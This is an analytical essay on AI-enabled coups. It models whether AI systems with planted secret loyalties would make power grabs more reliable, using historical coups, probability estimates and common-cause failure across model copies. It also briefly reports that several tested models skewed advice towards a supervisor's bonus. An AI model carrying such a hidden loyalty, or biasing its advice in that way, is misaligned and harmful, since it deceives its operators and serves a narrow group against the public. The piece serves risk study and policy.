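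Hidden loyalty in machines also requires fewer human recruits, who can leak the plot. If each person who knows about a plot has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away before the day, a plot known to ten people has an 82 per cent chance of staying secret, and a plot known to a hundred has a 13 per cent chance. In Turkey, the leak reportedly came from a man who had just learned his role that night. A plotter has to brief people before they can act, even if only a few hours before, whereas a dormant model needs no briefing until the trigger arrives. But the people who installed the loyalty already know about it, and they may have known for years.

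Machines have an advantage over human conspirators on fear, waiting and recruitment, which were large parts of what went wrong in Moscow and Caracas. The argument that a robot army would abandon a coup as human soldiers have done relies on motives that the robots may not have.

### How hesitation could come back

The advantage is clearest for a simple mechanism that responds to a fixed signal. A model with a broad loyalty has to decide when to act. Prison may not deter it, but a failed attempt would expose its principal and destroy the plan. If it counts those losses, P is no longer zero. It and all the other systems that share its loyalty then have a reason to wait for signs that the coup is succeeding.

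Unlike officers in a coup, copies of one model that all receive the same information will probably reach the same decision, and each can expect the others to do so without communicating. But during a power grab their information would differ. A system outside parliament might see soldiers surrendering while a system at a remote base had lost its connection an hour earlier. In the 1944 plot against Hitler, the military districts received the plotters' orders at different times and with different people present, and they responded differently.

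Similarity also has a drawback, because copies of one model may all stop together. Human networks tend to fail unevenly, so officers in Paris could carry on for hours while the coup in Berlin was falling apart. For a small group with no reserves, relying on such copies could be better or worse than relying on the patchy support that human plotters usually receive.

An AI model can also hold back for reasons other than fear. In Anthropic's replays, the model became less likely to engage with its target after a notice prohibiting access, presumably not because it feared punishment. Training a model to respect such limits might also weaken a planted loyalty.

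Obedience in machines can also work against the plotters. The Portuguese gunner who would not fire helped the rebels, and an automated tank loyal to the government might have fired. Singh's strategy of bluffing officers into believing that the coup has already won depends on officers who want to be on the winning side. A robot that follows its lawful commander would not switch sides because the coup seemed to be winning. An army of machines, most of them loyal to the government and a few to the plotter, could therefore be harder to win over than an army of people, because none of the machines would be undecided. The plotter would probably do best with enough machines on the plotter's side to start the coup and enough nervous officers to complete it.

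### Failures that better soldiers would not have prevented

Some of the problems in these coups had more to do with missing information than with fear. The orders in Berlin went out late because the plotters did not know whether Hitler was dead. Faster and more loyal troops would have waited just as long, because the reports from three hundred miles away conflicted. A principal to whom thousands of machines were secretly loyal could face the same delay while trying to learn whether the president had escaped.

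Orders would also still conflict, because the systems around a model loyal to the plotters may obey the government. The plotters can also contradict each other. On 20 July, some plotters in Berlin heard from East Prussia that Hitler had survived, and then from Stauffenberg that he was dead.

These cases also suggest roughly how long a countermand takes. In Berlin, about three hours passed between the Valkyrie orders and Hitler's call to Remer. In Turkey, Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk roughly two and a half hours after the bridge was closed. In Spain, the king's broadcast came nearly seven hours after armed men entered parliament. A machine force could do a great deal in that time. But each of these groups of plotters also took control of important places within the first few hours, and the countermand still worked because the outcome depended on people who had not yet chosen a side.

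Turkey's failed coup is the strongest case against relying too heavily on equipment. Tanks went where their crews drove them, jets attacked targets in Ankara, and nobody has traced the failure to weapons that did not work. The plotters lost because their plan leaked, because they left the president free and a television channel on air, and because large numbers of civilians, journalists and police officers resisted. A hidden AI loyalty would have made a leak less likely, but it would have done little about the other problems unless it extended to the telephone networks and broadcasters too.

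Loyal robots might, however, kill far more readily than the soldiers on the Bosphorus bridge did, and crowds might then stay at home. It is hard to say how much this would help the plotter. Singh observes that strong plotters tend to take power quickly and almost without bloodshed, and that violence is usually a sign of weakness. Officers who saw robots firing on civilians might give in sooner, or they might conclude that the plotter had no other support. A visible malfunction could also hurt the plotter, because viewers who saw one robot stop in the street on live television would have good reason to wonder whether the others would work.

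Neither success rate for human plotters applies directly to someone with latent control. An executive at an AI company might have far more force at hand than the captains and colonels who succeeded 29 per cent of the time, but unlike them has no place in the military hierarchy. A defence minister belongs to the group that succeeded 76 per cent of the time, even without any hidden loyalty. The minister can also use a chain of command that has worked every day for years, and could keep the machines in reserve in case some officers refuse. The people who most need a secret, untested network have no open one to fall back on.

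## From the reliability of the parts to the decision to act

A principal deciding whether to act has to estimate the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hidden behaviour starts with a probability of 0.9 and does what the principal intended with a probability of 0.8. Operators then fail to countermand it with a probability of 0.7, and everyone else falls into line with a probability of 0.7. The chance of success is

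0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.35.

On these guesses, each of the four steps has at least a 70 per cent chance of going well, but all four must succeed, so the attempt fails about two times in three. The guess for activation is higher than the rate of about 70 per cent that Lamerton and Roger measured, because it assumes that a principal could use a clearer signal. The chance of success falls to 20 per cent if all four guesses are 10 percentage points too high, and rises to 58 per cent if they are all 10 points too low. Even a mechanism that always started and always did the right thing would raise the chance only to 49 per cent, because operators could still stop it and the rest of the army could still refuse to follow.

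### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

Matsuoka pointed out that each step may depend on the ones before it, so every probability in the multiplication has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Using separate averages for how often operators stop a rogue system and how often an army accepts a coup would miss this dependence, because early success makes both resistance and hesitation less likely. If nobody stops the machines in the first few hours, undecided officers will think the coup is winning, which Singh considers the main reason to join one.

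Suppose officers comply 95 per cent of the time when nobody has countermanded the machines, but only 12 per cent when somebody has. On average they still comply about 70 per cent of the time. But both steps now succeed in about 67 per cent of cases, up from 49 per cent, and the chance that the whole attempt succeeds rises from 35 to 48 per cent.

Past coups also suggest the steps are linked. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) sorts attempts between 1950 and 2021 by how much support they had. None of the 198 attempts classed as narrow conspiracies succeeded, compared with 71 of the 82 with broad popular support and 305 of the 559 in between. The labels may partly depend on the outcome, since a plot that the police break up early has no chance to attract support. Even so, the gap is much too wide for support and success to be unrelated.

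### Ten copies of one model

The systems may not be independent of one another either. Suppose a principal has ten systems, each with a 70 per cent chance of acting. Each might act or fail to act independently of the others, or either all ten might act or none might.

| Systems that have to act | Chance if independent | Chance if they share one fate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | over 99.9% | 70% |
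| At least six | 85% | 70% |
| At least seven | 65% | 70% |
| All ten | 3% | 70% |

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many units fail at once because they share a flaw. Identical copies carry this risk, but they also make it far more likely that all the units will work at once. They therefore help a principal who needs nearly all the systems but hurt one who needs only a few. If Davidson is right that a tenth of military systems might be enough, the principal in this example needs only one of the ten and would do better with systems that fail independently.

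Real systems would probably fall somewhere in between. Even a modest amount of sharing removes most of the safety that spares provide. If a fifth of each system's 30 per cent chance of failure comes from a flaw they all share, all ten fail together about 6 per cent of the time, compared with about six times in a million if their failures were fully independent.

*AI enabled coups a small group could use AI to seize power*, a summary of Forethought's report, points out that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. This would make a loyalty easy to spread, but any fault in the original systems could spread with it. The shared origin could also help defenders, since a method that stops one copy will probably stop the others. Banerjee argues that a loyalty planted at one company is unlikely to have a counterpart at another, so the shared risk would mostly be confined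 to one developer's models.

Lamerton and Roger measured the activation rate across many different conversations, so it doesn't show how strongly the behavior of copies in the same situation is correlated. Ten such copies might split seven to three or all do the same thing.

### The odds that justify an attempt

Whether a 35 per cent chance is good enough depends on what the principal stands to gain and lose. Let G be the gain from success and L the loss from failure, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the chance of success, acting is better on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

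p > L / (L + G).

Baker and colleagues use an equivalent threshold for each person deciding whether to join a coup. A plotter with as much to lose as to gain needs a 50 per cent chance of success. One with four times as much to lose as to gain needs 80 per cent, and one with a quarter as much needs 20 per cent. A 35 per cent chance justifies an attempt only if the plotter has nearly twice as much to gain as to lose.

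Under this rule, not knowing the odds is not in itself a reason to hold back. Suppose a principal thinks the mechanism is equally likely to have a 90 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of success. The principal should then act as if the chance were 55 per cent. A principal who could rehearse safely would find out which chance was the true one and act only if it was 90 per cent.

- If the threshold is 50 per cent, the principal who cannot rehearse always acts and takes power 55 per cent of the time. The one who can rehearse acts half as often and takes power 45 per cent of the time.
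- If the threshold is 60 per cent, the principal who cannot rehearse never acts. The one who can still takes power 45 per cent of the time.

The lack of a rehearsal therefore prevents coups when the principal's best guess is below the threshold, but makes them slightly more common when it is above. However, many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, so they would hold back more often than this rule implies.

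### Why about half of coups succeed

Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters launch a coup as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. If so, the success rate of coups reflects how plotters weigh risk against reward and reveals little about the strength of the governments they attack. In Capozza's model, this is why about half of coups succeed and why that share has barely changed while attempts have become much rarer.

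Baker and colleagues found that 376 of 839 coup attempts succeeded, or 45 per cent, counting at most one attempt per country per year. The success rate stayed fairly stable even as attempts became somewhat less common in recent decades. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 coups since 1950 and over 12,000 country-years, each being one country in one year. Coups were therefore rare, yet about half succeeded, which suggests that plotters are selective about when they try. In a statistical analysis, the dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* also found that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone makes an attempt.

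By the same reasoning, an unreliable mechanism would lead to fewer attempts. Suppose a principal needs a 50 per cent chance of success. If the hidden mechanism always works, the principal can act once the political circumstances offer a 50 per cent chance. If it works only 80 per cent of the time, the circumstances have to offer 62.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 62.5 is 50. Such circumstances are rarer, but any attempt will still have a 50 per cent chance. If the mechanism works less than half the time, no circumstances are good enough, and a well-informed principal will never act.

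Unreliability may therefore prevent some coup attempts without causing the rest to fail. Evidence that secretly loyal machines usually malfunction should not reassure a government already facing a coup by them. The principal may have chosen this moment because everything else was unusually favourable.

A success rate near one half doesn't prove that Capozza is right, because it could also be an average of groups with very different rates. In the study by Albrecht and colleagues, for example, political insiders succeeded 76 per cent of the time and other officers 29 per cent. By Capozza's argument, that gap could also arise because a defence minister has more to lose than a captain and so waits for better odds.

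Capozza also treats a coup as a contest within the elite, in which a plotter's weight comes from arms, command and proximity, and a larger crowd adds nothing. An AI company executive with latent control might have the arms but lack command and proximity. A reputation for savagery helps plotters up to a point, because undecided people fear being on the losing side. Beyond that point it deters the undecided, since a junta that purges freely is not worth joining. A principal whose robots seemed merciless could have the same problem when trying to win over human officers.

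### Whether comfortable people would take the risk

In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan suggested that the heads of AI companies might be deterred by much smaller risks. They seem to have pleasant lives, so even a one-in-twenty chance of disaster could be too much for them. He was thinking of an AI that deceives the company too and takes power from the executive who seized it, rather than one that misfires. Someone who refuses to act at a 95 per cent chance of success must think that failure would be more than 19 times as bad as success would be good. That is a reasonable view if failure means AI takes over the world.

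Davidson answered that a company will already have accepted some risk of this kind when it releases a powerful model, perhaps 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent. Training the model to be secretly loyal would teach it to deceive, but he saw no reason this would make it turn against the company. Filan replied that a plotter would also have to give the AI more power than the company had planned. Davidson thought this was a good point, because a coup becomes much harder if a rival's AI controls half the military. A plotter would therefore want to deploy quickly, and a company that feared its own AI might hesitate. But he expected companies to spread their systems widely anyway, and Filan accepted that a little extra deployment would probably not change an executive's mind.

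Davidson's answer works less well against the risk of an ordinary failed coup. A company that releases a model already bears the risk that the model has goals of its own, but its chief executive risks prison for treason only by plotting a coup. In the worked example the chance of failure is about 65 per cent, not 5 per cent, so a comfortable executive has more reason to hold back than Filan's argument suggested.

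The history of coups weakly supports this. Baker and colleagues found fewer attempts in richer and faster-growing countries, which in their model means people there have less to gain from a coup relative to what they would lose. They don't interpret this as proof of cause and effect, and national averages are poor evidence about one ambitious person.

Davidson doesn't expect deterrence to remove the danger. When Filan asked about the United States, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at roughly 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". He reasoned that some steps were fairly likely but perhaps two had only about a 40 per cent chance each. In the first, a company leader would have to be willing to do something as egregious as planting a secret loyalty, and manage it before the world introduced checks to prevent it. In the second, the plan would have to work. As he talked, he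 wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or a head of state.

Multiplying Davidson's probabilities for the decision to attempt a coup and for its technical success gives 16 per cent. But the two are probably not independent, because leaders are more likely to attempt a coup when they have good reason to think it will work. If the two always went together, the combined chance would be 40 per cent. Davidson's numbers are too rough for much precision, but treating the two as independent probably understates the danger.

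### Waiting, moving slowly and moving early

A principal who thinks the odds are too poor can wait for them to improve. Davidson expects that a company leader considering a secret loyalty may be told for a long time that they might get caught, until AI can devise a safer plan. But waiting gives operators time to replace the model and investigators time to invent better tests. Suppose the gain from success is twice the loss from failure, exposure is as bad as failure, and a year's wait would raise the chance of success from 35 to 50 per cent. Waiting is then better only if the risk of exposure during that year is below 30 per cent.

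A head of state, who has less need for secrecy, can instead take power in stages. Davidson describes such a leader claiming a legitimate reason for each step and defeating opponents one at a time. For example, the leader might put obedient AI systems into the armed forces, ignore a court ruling and then replace officials who object. The leader can avoid unnecessary force because it gradually becomes clear that nobody can stop them. Davidson cites Venezuela and Hungary as countries where leaders gradually weakened checks on their power without AI.

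Moving gradually also solves much of the rehearsal problem. Each small step is a trial in the real institutions, whose officials decide whether to resist. If a step fails, the leader has usually lost little and can try another way. But opponents also learn from each step, and they have more time to organise than they would during a sudden coup.

Company executives can't follow this route as easily, because they have no public office to expand. Other groups could instead try to gain influence over the companies. The 2026 forum post *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* suggests that plotters might pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever institution controls access to the most capable AI. This might give them a large advantage without relying on a hidden trigger that could fail when they try to seize power.

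Fear of exposure can have the opposite effect from caution and make a principal act sooner. Someone who has already planted a loyalty isn't safe if they do nothing, because an investigator may still find it in a stored copy of the model. Let h be the chance of this happening, and suppose discovery would cost as much as a failed coup. The principal should then act when

p > (1 − h) × L / (L + G).

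If the gain and the loss are equal and there is no risk of discovery, the threshold for acting is a 50 per cent chance of success, so a principal with a 35 per cent chance does nothing. If the risk of discovery is 40 per cent, the threshold falls to 30 per cent and the same principal acts. The Turkish plotters of 2016 faced a more urgent version of this choice. After an officer reported their plan, they moved the coup forward by several hours.

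Better detection may therefore discourage people from planting a loyalty but lead those who have already planted one to use it sooner. Governments could reduce the pressure to act sooner by offering leniency to insiders who confess before anyone has used the loyalty, since insiders would then risk less by stopping.

### Misjudged odds and failed attempts

These calculations assume that principals judge their chances correctly, but people who plan coups may be unusually confident. They may also have few advisers, since each one could expose the plot. Asking an AI model for advice may not correct a misjudgment, because five of the eight models that So and Imas tested skewed their recommendations towards a supervisor's bonus.

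Poor evidence can increase the number of attempts even if people are not overconfident on average. Suppose many potential principals each have a true chance of success of 35 per cent and would act if they believed it was above 50 per cent. None of them would act if they knew the true figure. If their estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 7 per cent of them will overestimate their chance enough to act. If a lack of rehearsals doubles the standard deviation to 20 points, about 23 per cent will. A careful person would allow for this by distrusting a surprisingly high estimate, but people who do this are less likely to act.

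Most of these ill-judged attempts would fail, but a failed attempt can still do lasting harm. *The Rush To Personalize*, a study by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin of dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, found that dictators often concentrated power rapidly in their own hands after surviving a coup attempt. A failed coup reveals who is disloyal and gives the dictator a reason and an opportunity to remove them. Failed assassinations and civil war outbreaks did not have the same effect, which supports the view that the threat has to come from inside the regime.

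In Libya, for instance, army officers and some members of the twelve-man ruling council tried to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 1975. After the attempt failed, the council shrank to five members, and the regime abolished it two years later. Members of Gaddafi's tribe, and later his family, began to fill sensitive security posts.

Timoneda and colleagues argue that failed coups much more typically discourage leaders from sharing power, although some earlier research suggested that they could encourage it. The economic harm seems to come mainly from successful coups. In *Coups and Economic Crises*, Bjørnskov (2022) examined more than 1,200 economic crises between 1950 and 2019 and found that successful coups were the main kind of coup that caused them.

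Evidence from dictatorships may not apply to a democracy that survives an AI-enabled coup attempt. But the democracy's leader would have a persuasive reason to take personal command of every military AI system, and frightened legislators might agree. The failure of the plotter's secret control could then help the leader gain the same control openly.
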